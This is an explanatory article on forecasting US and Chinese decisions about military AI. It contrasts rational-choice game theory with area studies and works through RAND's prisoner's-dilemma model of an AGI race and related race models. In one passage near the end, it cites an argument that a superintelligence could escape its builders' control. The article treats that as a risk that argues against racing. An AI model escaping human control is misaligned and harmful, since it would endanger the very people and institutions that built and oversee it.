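# Forecasting rival states' decisions on military AI: game-theoretic models and country expertise

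## What is being forecast, and by which two approaches?

Forecasting a rival state's decisions on military AI means predicting what its government will do with a technology whose value nobody can yet measure. Four decisions matter most. The first is whether to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work. The second is whether to field weapons that pick and attack targets without a human order for each strike. The third is whether to keep people in control of the use of force or hand part of that control to machines. The fourth is whether to keep any agreements it signs on these matters. For American analysts the rival is usually China, while Chinese analysts ask the same questions about the United States.

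Such forecasts have effects even when they are wrong. If Washington expects Beijing to race, it has a reason to start its own program early, and that program gives Beijing reason to expect the same of Washington. A state that wrongly forecasts a rival's restraint (a state's choice to slow, limit or forgo a capability it could pursue) may fall behind.

Researchers make these forecasts in two ways. Some start from a general theory of how rational actors behave and treat China as one more case. Others start from China's history, language, institutions and leaders, and generalize later, if at all. Political scientists were already debating the two approaches in the 1990s, often with Japan as the example, and much of the vocabulary dates from then.

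### Starting from a general model

In a rational-choice model, actors choose whatever best serves their preferences, given what they believe. Game theory is the mathematics used when the result of each choice depends on what others choose. *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (Walt, 1999), a critical review of such models in the study of war and security, lists what a modeler has to supply. The modeler needs a set of players, often whole states, each treated as a single actor. Each player needs a ranking of the possible outcomes that is complete (it can compare any two) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). The modeler also has to state what each player knows whenever it moves, and how the moves lead to outcomes. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome.

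Two villages fish the same lake, and each can keep to a catch limit or break it. In one version, there is no penalty for breaking the limit. In the other, a wholesaler pays a village less if it breaks the limit while its neighbor keeps it, which costs the offender 3. If both break the limit, the wholesaler has no other supplier and pays as before.

| Village A | Village B | Payoffs to A and B, no wholesaler | Payoffs to A and B, with wholesaler |
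|---|---|---|---|
| keeps limit | keeps limit | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| keeps limit | fishes hard | 2, 8 | 2, 5 |
| fishes hard | keeps limit | 8, 2 | 5, 2 |
| fishes hard | fishes hard | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Without the wholesaler, A does better by fishing hard whether B keeps the limit (8 instead of 6) or not (4 instead of 2). The same is true for B, so both fish hard and get 4, though both would prefer the 6 they would have got by keeping the limit. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Their pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, which means no actor can gain by changing only its own choice.

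The wholesaler changes one number in the game. If B keeps the limit, A now does best to keep it too (6 against 5). If B fishes hard, A should still fish hard. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both villages keep the limit and one where both overfish. This is a coordination game, so the result depends on what each side expects of the other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping the limit. Keeping the limit is then worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*, to A, and fishing hard is worth 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + *p*. A does better by keeping the limit only if *p* is above two-thirds. A village that thinks its neighbor is 60 percent likely to keep the limit should therefore fish hard, even though both villages would be better off if both kept it.

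A forecast of the neighbor's choice doesn't change what A does in the prisoner's dilemma, because A fishes hard either way, but it determines what A does in the coordination game. The payoffs determine which of these games two states are playing, and the mathematics doesn't explain where the payoffs come from.

Walt writes that an equilibrium is a prediction within a model. If the game accurately represents the situation and the modeler has made no algebra mistakes, the equilibria are the only logically possible outcomes. These conditions are demanding, and many people who speak of a prisoner's dilemma never test them. Walt borrows a distinction from the game theorist Barry O'Neill between "proto-game theory", which uses the mathematics as a convenient vocabulary or an analogy, and work that solves a specific game to analyze a particular interaction. A remark that two powers are "in a prisoner's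 dilemma" is often only an analogy and not yet a forecast, because nobody has defended the payoffs.

### Thin and thick rationality

Modelers disagree about how much to assume about the actors. The thin conception of rationality assumes only that actors choose consistently in pursuit of whatever goals they have, so a government that gave up economic growth to keep its ideology pure could be rational. The thick conception also specifies the goals in advance, such as security, power, or wealth. Thin rationality is easy to believe but yields almost no forecast by itself. Specifying the goals makes forecasts possible, though they can turn out to be wrong.

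The best-known illustration comes from elections. *Irrational Exuberance* (Cohn 1999), a magazine account of the fight over rational choice, retells it. A theory that assumes people vote to change the result predicts that they will stay at home, because one vote almost never changes it. Yet tens of millions of people vote. William Riker, who founded the leading school of rational-choice political science at the University of Rochester, and Peter Ordeshook revised the theory by adding the "psychic gratification" that people get from voting. The revised theory predicts that people will vote if this gratification is large enough. Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, two Yale political scientists, replied in a 1994 book that this amounted to saying that people vote when it makes them feel good or when they feel obliged to, and left open why they feel that way.

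The original theory made a false forecast. The repaired theory fits any turnout unless someone measures the gratification separately. Anyone who models states may be tempted to make the same kind of repair. When a state that is supposed to want only security does something that makes it less secure, the modeler can always add a desire for prestige. This improves the model only if there was already evidence of that desire, and the evidence has to come from outside the model.

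### Starting from the country

Area studies is research on one country or region that relies on its language, history, institutions and sources. During the Second World War, the US government's area studies work was done mainly in the Research and Analysis Branch of the Office of Strategic Services, its wartime intelligence agency, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Early Cold War Research and the Enduring Relevance Question*. This kind of scholarship has therefore long been linked to judgments about foreign governments.

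An area specialist who wants to know whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, will field a certain weapon asks who has to approve it and what the Party has told its own officers, in Chinese, about such weapons. The specialist also asks what happened the last time the army wanted something similar and what the present leader has staked on the question. The result is a judgment about one government, often without a number.

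Among other things, the specialist looks for strategic culture, the lasting beliefs and habits about the use of force within a state's leadership and military. A. Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies China, told The Harvard Crimson in *Area Studies vs. Rational Choice* that people internalize some behavior so deeply that they never question it, and that rational-choice scholars had traditionally not looked at such behavior. A model may therefore assign a payoff to an option that a general would never consider.

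Country knowledge should prevent mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that a foreign government reasons and values things as one's own does. Merkx (1998) described this error without using the term in an *Editor's Foreword* to the *Latin American Research Review*. Merkx wrote that from the Spanish conquest to the US interventions in Grenada and Panama, outsiders had blundered in Latin America by applying models from other places and never correcting them to fit the region. A thick model is especially open to this mistake because someone has to specify the foreign government's goals, and the modeler's own goals come to mind most easily.

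Area specialists need not explain everything by culture. Chalmers Johnson (1988), a political scientist and Japan specialist, attributed Japan's economic success to government policy, above all industrial policy. Johnson thought that leading thinkers used talk of Japan's "cultural uniqueness" as an excuse to avoid facing a case that did not suit their theories, and that others altered the facts to fit.

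### The dispute of the 1990s

The open fight began in a newsletter with *Area Studies and the Discipline*, which Bates (1996) wrote as president of the comparative politics section of the American Political Science Association. The SSRC, which had organized much American research on foreign regions, had just decided to abolish its area committees, and Bates reported a consensus in the academy that area studies "has failed to generate scientific knowledge". Bates wrote that many scholars thought area specialists had defected to the humanities, lagged in statistics and mathematics, and objected to new methods that they lacked the training to understand. The methodologist Gary King went further in a 1996 article, which Pepinsky (2025) recalls in *Comparative Politics Needs Area Studies, and Area Studies Needs Comparative Politics*, urging scientists to try to show that "context makes no difference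 whatsoever".

Bates argued for general theory on the grounds that it can be tested and applied elsewhere. When a theory implies a claim about one village or ministry, checking that claim tests the theory, and what survives can be tried in another country. According to Cohn, years of fieldwork in Africa had led Bates to rational choice, because the prevailing theories of developing countries seemed so far from conditions there.

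In a 1997 reply, *Preconception vs. Observation*, Chalmers Johnson made the opposing charge that rational-choice scholars decide beforehand what politicians and officials want and then find it. Johnson had long mocked the idea that only foreign countries are "areas", and in *Political Science and East Asian Area Studies* called the study of American government "the biggest area study of them all". Bates partly agreed, conceding that the more sophisticated students of American politics had come to see that their hard-won science was itself tied to one area. John Harbeson, an Africa specialist, made the complaint more sharply in a 1997 letter to the section's newsletter. Harbeson wrote that theory in comparative politics still relied on American and European experience and needed testing across many regions before anyone called it general. Merkx also had figures against the picture of defectors.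 Of the graduate degrees from federally funded area centers between 1991 and 1994, 91.5 percent were in ordinary disciplines or professions and only 8.5 percent in area studies.

Behind the insults was a factual disagreement about who ruled Japan. Kang (1995), in *Response to Reed on Rational Choice*, an email to a forum on Japanese social science, summarized the two positions. Johnson held that the trade and industry ministry, MITI, dominated, while Frances Rosenbluth, who worked with rational-choice models, held that politicians had some power. Kang asked how anyone could settle that. It is hard to settle because the same evidence can fit either view. If a ministry drafts the laws and no politician interferes, the ministry may be in charge. But officials may also know what the politicians would punish and never propose it, in which case the politicians are in charge without having to intervene.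 A forecaster who wants to know whether a rival's leader or its armed forces will decide about a weapon has the same problem.

Both sides also made forecasts about Japan that were disputed or wrong. Rosenbluth and Mark Ramseyer argued that electoral reform would drastically disrupt Japan's parties. Once most seats came from single-member districts, they expected a rapid decline in the factions and personal support machines that the old rules had rewarded. Krauss and Pekkanen, who could draw on several years under the new system, disputed this with detailed research, as Stockwin relates in *Japanese Politics*. Among the specialists, Johnson and a co-author, E. B. Keehn, wrote of Japan's "ascendancy" over the global economy. The National Interest's *Making Sense of Japan* quotes them among writings that expected Japan's economy to outgrow that of the United States by the end of the century,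 which did not happen.

### What counted as explaining and predicting

The two camps meant different things by "explain" and "predict." For Riker, whom Walt quotes, explaining an outcome means showing that it had to happen given the conditions before it, and an equilibrium shows this. A prediction, in this usage, is any checkable claim that follows from the model, even one about the past. Some modelers were reluctant to abandon a theory whose predictions failed. Dennis Chong of Northwestern University, in a reply to Green and Shapiro that Cohn quotes, held that only a better theory can refute a theory, and that disconfirming facts cannot.

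Merkx held nearly the opposite view, that a theory should be judged by how well it matches the real world rather than by its internal consistency. For most area specialists, explaining an event meant showing why the particular people involved acted as they did, given their circumstances and beliefs. They said less about prediction, and offered governments something closer to advice. Cohn gives the example of Kosovo in 1999, where the history of Serb militancy and the workings of Balkan governments were more useful to a policymaker than a comparison with the massacres in Rwanda.

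Modelers also disagreed among themselves about how to judge a model. Some thought it only had to give the right outcome, while others, Walt notes, wanted it to match how people actually reached the decision. Getting the outcome right may be enough when explaining a single past event. Forecasters have more reason to want the stricter standard, because a model that was right for the wrong reasons can fail once circumstances change.

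### Bates's proposal to combine them

Critics of the 1996 letter tended to skip its second half, where Bates said he did not welcome the decline of area studies and asked for "mutual infusion". In a longer article, also titled *Area Studies and the Discipline*, Bates (1997) used an example from Zambia to show what that would involve. The anthropologist Elizabeth Colson had found that the Plateau Tonga lived peaceably and shared what they had, yet deeply feared their neighbors' envy and anger. Colson concluded that this fear kept the peace, because people behaved well to avoid the violence that a quarrel would set off. Bates pointed out that, in game-theoretic terms, courtesy is an equilibrium sustained by beliefs about what would follow a breach. Writing the explanation as a game makes the analyst ask what else must be true if it is right. For instance, one might expect manners to worsen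 wherever people stopped fearing revenge.

Game-theoretic models in turn depend on country expertise. Bates imagined an observer who sees a faction leader withhold patronage from a follower. The leader could be defecting for the first time, which would be a political rupture, or punishing the follower for something done earlier, which may lead to a reconciliation. The act looks the same in both cases, and only someone who knows the history can tell which game is being played. An analyst who watches a state suspend its part of an arms agreement is in the same position.

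In *Symbol and Strategy in Comparative Political Analysis* (1997), James Johnson, a political theorist at Rochester, identified another point where the models need local knowledge. Many games have several equilibria, as the lake example does once the wholesaler appears, and the theory alone does not settle which one the players will reach. Thomas Schelling, an early theorist of strategy, had suggested that players settle on one using seemingly incidental details, such as symbols and traditions. James Johnson concluded that modelers already rely on culture at this point, usually without admitting it.

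Cohn reports that many in the field distrusted the offer of "mutual infusion" and saw it as a polite name for a hierarchy in which area specialists would gather facts for the theorists. They had some reason for suspicion, since Riker's department at Rochester had got the university to count statistics toward its second foreign language requirement.

The dispute has since become less heated. Pepinsky judges that the rational-choice revolution mostly failed, and doubts that anyone would now say scholars should aim to prove context irrelevant. With Jordan Gans-Morse and Daniel Gingerich, Pepinsky analyzed about 4,500 articles in leading journals from 1980 to 2020 and surveyed American political scientists. They found that research had moved from theory toward evidence, and from cross-country datasets toward studies of particular countries and regions, and concluded that the two sides are increasingly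 compatible. But area studies faces major funding cuts in the United States, Europe, Australia and Japan, Pepinsky writes, and only China is spending more on it. If so, expertise on China may become scarcer in the countries that most want to forecast what China will do.

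## How does a game-theoretic model forecast a race or restraint?

An analyst can model the AI race without reading Chinese. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) does so with a model small enough to work through in full. In it, two states, most obviously the United States and China, each weigh the benefits of reaching AGI first against the dangers of hurrying.

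### The choices and the payoffs

Each state chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, in which it develops AGI faster by moving resources away from reducing risk. A state that chooses the baseline still works on AGI and may well develop it first, so restraint in this model means only keeping those resources on reducing risk. Both states choose once, at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them then develops AGI.

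The first state to develop AGI receives *A*, everything it expects to gain from building and using the technology. The other receives *B*, the value of adopting what its rival has built. The first-mover advantage is *A* − *B*, the extra value a state expects from developing the technology before its rival.

If both states choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the state that stayed at baseline is first with probability *x*, which lies between 0 and 0.5.

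The model subtracts the last quantity, *c*, from both states' payoffs when AGI arrives if at least one of them accelerated. It stands for the dangers of hurried development, such as an AGI that nobody can control, new weapons of mass destruction, or instability between great powers. It is the same size whether one state accelerated or both did. It also applies when the careful state wins, which is odd, because that state's AGI should be safer.

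A state's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. If state 1 stays at baseline while state 2 accelerates, state 1 gets *A* with probability *x* and *B* with probability 1 − *x*, and loses *c* either way. Its expected payoff is therefore *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*. The other expected payoffs in the table follow in the same way.

| State 1 | State 2 | Expected payoff to state 1 | Expected payoff to state 2 |
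|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* |
| baseline | accelerated | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| accelerated | baseline | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| accelerated | accelerated | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

### Deriving the test

Suppose state 1 expects state 2 to stay at baseline. If state 1 does the same, it can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second leaves (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*, so accelerating pays if

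(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a state gains by accelerating alone. Doing so raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and being first rather than second is worth *A* − *B*.

Now suppose state 1 expects state 2 to accelerate. State 1 will lose *c* whatever it does. Accelerating too raises its chance of being first from *x* back to 0.5, which is again worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but this time there is no additional loss. Accelerating is therefore the better reply as long as being first is better than being second.

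A state therefore always answers acceleration with acceleration, so the forecast depends on how it answers restraint. If the gain from jumping ahead is greater than *c*, the state also accelerates when its rival shows restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than *c*, the best answer to restraint is restraint, and the game is a coordination game in which mutual baseline and mutual acceleration are both stable.

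Abraham and colleagues summarize this as weighing the benefits of being first against the risks of accelerating. Their inequality favors restraint more than that summary suggests. Since *x* is above zero, the gain from jumping ahead is always less than half of the first-mover advantage. A shared loss of half the advantage is therefore enough to rule out the prisoner's dilemma.

### One race, two costs

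Abraham and colleagues assign no values to these quantities, so for illustration let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. The gain from jumping ahead is 0.2 × 80, or 16. Before subtracting the shared cost, a state that accelerates alone can expect 76, and a rival that stays at baseline can expect 44. The table gives the results for one shared cost below the threshold of 16 and one above it.

| State 1 | State 2 | Payoffs to 1 and 2, *c* = 10 | Payoffs to 1 and 2, *c* = 25 |
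|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| baseline | accelerated | 34, 66 | 19, 51 |
| accelerated | baseline | 66, 34 | 51, 19 |
| accelerated | accelerated | 50, 50 | 35, 35 |

When *c* is 10, a state does better by accelerating whether its rival stays at baseline (66 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 34). The model therefore forecasts a race, and neither state could credibly promise to hold back. Each gets 50, which is 10 less than if both had stayed at baseline, because accelerating lowers each payoff by *c* and each state still has an even chance of being first.

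When *c* is 25, a state should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (a payoff of 60 against 51) and accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate (35 against 19). The model therefore no longer forecasts a single outcome.

The same payoffs can be used to calculate how much trust restraint requires, though Abraham and colleagues do not do so. Let *q* be the probability that state 1 assigns to state 2 staying at baseline. By the same calculation as for the two villages, staying at baseline is better for state 1 if *q* is above 0.64. In general, *q* has to be above the gain from jumping ahead divided by *c*. A state needs to be about 94 percent sure that its rival will stay at baseline if *c* is 17, but only 16 percent sure if *c* is 100. The test classifies both cases as coordination games, but a forecaster should treat them very differently.

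The race remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes. If *c* is 1,000, representing the ruin of both countries, each state gets −940 when both accelerate. A state that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates does worse, at −956. Staying at baseline doesn't prevent the catastrophe, so the state does better by trying to be first.

This result comes from the assumption that a second accelerating state adds nothing to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose instead that the danger lowers each state's payoff by 25 if one state accelerates and by 45 if both do. A state facing an accelerating rival now gets 15 by accelerating and 19 by staying at baseline. It also does better at baseline if the rival holds back, so restraint becomes the only equilibrium. Other models also allow for this outcome, including the model of two rival firms in *Cooperating against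 Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

### Arguing about the inputs

A disagreement about the AI race can often be restated as a disagreement about the value of one of these variables. Someone who thinks crash programs mostly waste money would set *x* close to 0.5. At *x* = 0.45, the gain from jumping ahead falls from 16 to 4. Abraham and colleagues mention a related possibility, that rushed development causes small accidents and a public backlash that slows the state down.

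The political scientist James Fearon makes an argument that bears on *A* − *B* in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. He thinks AGI is unlikely to help a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. To remove that threat, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroys all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. Even if a missile defense were perfect, the rival could smuggle its bombs in or deliver them some other way. Fearon points to North Korea,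 which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

If Fearon is right, the military part of the first-mover advantage is small. Lowering *A* from 100 to 60 in the example reduces the gain from jumping ahead to 8, so a shared cost of 10 is enough to make restraint stable. However, the economic part of the advantage might still be large, and governments in the model act on what they believe. A government convinced that AGI would bring it dominance will act on a high *A* even if Fearon is right.

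Estimates of AI's economic value don't settle the question either. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, but that is the total for the whole world, and the test depends on the difference in value between coming first and coming second.

### Playing until AGI arrives

Governments can revise their AI plans every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat. Repetition can make cooperation possible. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, both will defect in it because they have no future cooperation to lose. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If they don't know when the game will end, the fear of losing later cooperation can keep both cooperating. The race to AGI will end, because AGI arrives only once, but nobody knows when.

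In the repeated version, *p* is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If AGI arrives, the states receive the payoffs from the first table. Otherwise, they collect interim returns from the AI they have so far and play again. Each gets *C* if both are at baseline and *D* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets *F* and the other gets *E*.

At first, let each state pick a strategy at the outset and keep it until the end. On average, *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds pass without AGI, which is one round if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. The long-run value of a strategy is its payoff when AGI arrives, plus its interim return multiplied by that number of rounds. Restraint is then the better answer to restraint if

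(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c* < (*C* − *F*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The left side is the temptation to accelerate in the single-round game. The right side is what a lone accelerator gives up while it waits. With a shared cost of 10, the temptation is 16 − 10, or 6. Let *C* be 3 and *F* be 2, perhaps because a crash program takes chips and engineers away from products that already earn money. Restraint is stable if *p*/(1 − *p*) is above 6, so *p* must be above six-sevenths, or about 0.86. Above that threshold, the delay before AGI arrives is enough on its own to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

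States can also make their choices depend on what has happened before. Under the strategy called grim trigger, both stay at baseline until one of them accelerates, and from then on both accelerate forever. A state that breaks the arrangement has a head start for just one round. Restraint holds if

*c* + (*C* − *D*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side contains the losses from breaking the arrangement, which are the interim returns that a permanent race destroys and the shared danger. The right side contains the gains, which are the chance that AGI arrives during the head start and one round of the lone accelerator's returns. With *D* at 1, *E* at 0, and the other numbers as before, the two sides are equal when *p* is one-third.

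The next table shows the value of each course to the state making the decision, with *c* at 10.

| *p* | Average rounds before AGI | Both stay at baseline | It accelerates, rival never responds | It accelerates, rival follows for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 60.75 | 66.5 | 63.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 63 | 68 | 59.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 72 | 74 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 87 | 84 | 61.5 |

When AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving in the next round (*p* = 0.2), the state should accelerate even though its rival will retaliate, because there will probably be no time for the retaliation to hurt. At *p* = 0.5 and 0.8, it should hold back if it expects retaliation and accelerate if it doesn't. At *p* = 0.9, it should hold back whether or not it expects retaliation, provided its rival is also holding back.

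By this reasoning, restraint gets harder to keep as AGI gets closer. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches the same result with a later model in which states can cheat in secret. Detection speed matters for the same reason, since a round is best understood as the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving each year. If the rival needs one year, *p* is 0.5 and the threat of retaliation can work. If it needs two, *p* falls to 0.25 and, with the other numbers unchanged, the threat fails. Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend ways for each state to verify what the other is doing.

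A long wait can undermine restraint if accelerating also earns more in the meantime. For example, when *c* is 25, restraint is stable in a single round. But if *F* rises to 4, a lone accelerator gains an extra 1 in each round of waiting, and with fixed strategies restraint breaks down once *p* is above 0.9. Grim trigger still works with these numbers, but only if the rival notices the acceleration. Finding out whether *C* or *F* is larger would require studying the AI industry.

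Even when restraint passes these tests, it is only one possible outcome. Abraham and colleagues note that in every version of the game they analyze, a state that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

### Assumptions that carry the forecast

The model gives both states the same *A*, *B* and *c* and assumes they see these values alike, so we can use a single inequality to predict what both will do. If one government put *c* at 10 and the other at 25, the test would give a different answer for each. Abraham and colleagues list identical payoffs and shared perceptions as limitations. They also cite evidence that the United States may care more about developing frontier models and China more about diffusion, the spread and everyday use of a technology across an economy or military. A state that mainly wants to use AGI might value second place nearly as much as first, and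 would then have little reason to hurry.

The model also assumes complete information, meaning that each state knows the other's payoffs, the risks and the probabilities, and is unsure only of the other's choice. Real governments have to guess what foreign leaders fear, a limit that Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge. The limit is most serious in the coordination game, where a state's decision depends on its estimate of *q*, which it cannot work out without knowing the other's payoffs.

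In this model, each government sets the national pace and its companies follow. Abraham and colleagues recognize that states, firms and researchers are running several overlapping races, and they suggest adding firms as players in later work. They do not list a government's control over its own firms as a separate limitation, though it may be the model's most doubtful assumption. A government could sincerely choose baseline while a laboratory it barely supervises accelerates. RAND later modeled part of this problem and concluded that a state without oversight of its own AI industry cannot credibly commit to restraint. The old debate over whether officials or politicians ruled Japan was also about who in a country actually decides.

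In the model, AGI is certain to arrive and exactly one state develops it. Abraham and colleagues say future work could drop the certainty. In the single-round game, a 50 percent chance of AGI would halve both the expected gain from jumping ahead and the expected shared cost, so comparing them would give the same result. The certainty matters if accelerating also has a cost that a state cannot recover. Suppose a crash program costs 4 whether or not it succeeds, and the shared cost, *c*, is 10. If AGI is certain, accelerating against a restrained rival gains 16 − 10 − 4, or 2. If AGI has a 50 percent chance, the same move gains 8 − 5 − 4, or −1, and restraint becomes stable. A government that doubts AGI will arrive may therefore hold back even if it fears AGI no more than a government that expects it.

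In the repeated game, *p* is also the same whatever the states do. Accelerating changes which state is likely to be first, but it does not bring AGI any sooner. This is a strange way to model a race, and it leaves out the most common argument for slowing down, that it allows more time to make AI safe. Abraham and colleagues say that *p* might change as knowledge accumulates, but they do not discuss making it depend on the states' choices.

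The paper does discuss the possibility that second place is better than first, because the laggard can learn from the leader's efforts. In that case *B* is larger than *A*, and restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. According to the paper's appendix, restraint can be the only equilibrium only if the baseline state is also the likelier one to be first, with *x* above 0.5. The model's payoffs do not require this. If *A* and *B* are swapped in the example, with *x* still at 0.3 and *c* at 10, a state gets 60 by staying at baseline and 34 by accelerating when its rival holds back, and 66 and 50 when its rival accelerates.

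### A forecast with an "if" in it

The model produces a conditional statement. If both governments see a first-mover advantage of 80, a 30 percent chance of winning from behind and a shared cost of 10, both will accelerate. It does not give the probability that China will race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own model, which identifies stable outcomes but does not predict what the other player will do.

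Getting a probability would take two more steps. First, the analyst would have to say how likely different values of *A*, *B*, *x* and *c* are, as the two governments see them. Suppose the analyst accepts the model, is sure the gain from jumping ahead is 16, and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that both governments put *c* below that and a 60 percent chance that both put it above. The model predicts a race in the first case, but in the second both a race and restraint are stable, so the probability of a race could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. Second, to narrow that range, the analyst would need to know what each government expects the other to do.

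## Why do similar models forecast both a race and a moratorium?

In RAND's 2025 model, restraint is possible only if the shared danger of rushing outweighs the gain from getting ahead. Other modelers using the same method have forecast outcomes ranging from an unavoidable race to a voluntary moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field). Most of the difference comes from a few values each modeler chose before solving the game.

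### Models in which everyone builds

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) that was published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

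Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team makes a small cut to its safety level *s*, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also makes disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With two teams, *µ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 1, and no race ends in disaster.

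In this model, no team can decline to build AI, so the model can forecast how dangerous a race will be but not a moratorium. At full enmity, a team gets a utility of 0 from either a rival's success or a disaster, so it considers a disaster no worse than losing. Later modelers got different forecasts largely by changing that assumption.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if all capabilities are known. A team that can see a rival close behind has the most reason to cut corners. But when enmity is halved (*e* = 0.5) and *µ* = 1, openness is safer than secrecy, with a risk of 42 percent if all capabilities are known and 56 percent if each team knows only its own.

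*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states and adds luck to the outcome. The decisive assumption is the value of a parameter, *m*, which sets how reliably a small lead wins the race. If one state is ahead by 0.2 after subtracting what it spends on safety, it wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 88 percent of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* approaches zero, cutting corners on safety hardly improves a state's chance of winning, so both states develop the technology as safely as they can. When *m* is high, they sacrifice safety for speed. In the example the paper plots, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches 6, and more dangerous above that.

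Nobody can observe *m* directly, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how confident officials and scientists sound. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it increased its spending enormously.

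Emery-Xu and colleagues' other cases show how much a state's behavior depends on what it thinks it knows. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. In the model, a state takes risks if it only suspects it is behind, but stops cutting corners if it can see it is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile race as an example of a state that only suspected it was behind. To forecast the race with the model in 1957, an analyst would first have had to judge how sure Washington was. The cases also don't test the model, because the modelers chose them as illustrations.

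In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often than people who were ahead. They were also more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. Governments may behave differently from individuals playing a game. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the laggard's behavior depends on hostility, and a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

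Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the type of government affect the payoffs. They suggest that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, because research on war finds that democracies take more care to limit casualties. A democracy racing an autocracy then responds to its rival's safety cuts by cutting safety too. An analyst who applies this to China takes a payoff for Beijing from the general category of autocracies, not from any study of Beijing.

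### Swapping two outcomes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument for racing as a game to criticize it. Each of two states either races or holds back. It gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. They trace the argument to four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that some other state is racing or will.

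In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea. A technology able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. A nuclear-armed rival that saw defeat coming might attack the project before it was finished. And the few people in charge of a successful project could overpower their own country's institutions.

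Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. The order is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual restraint ranks above racing alone. That makes it a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma.

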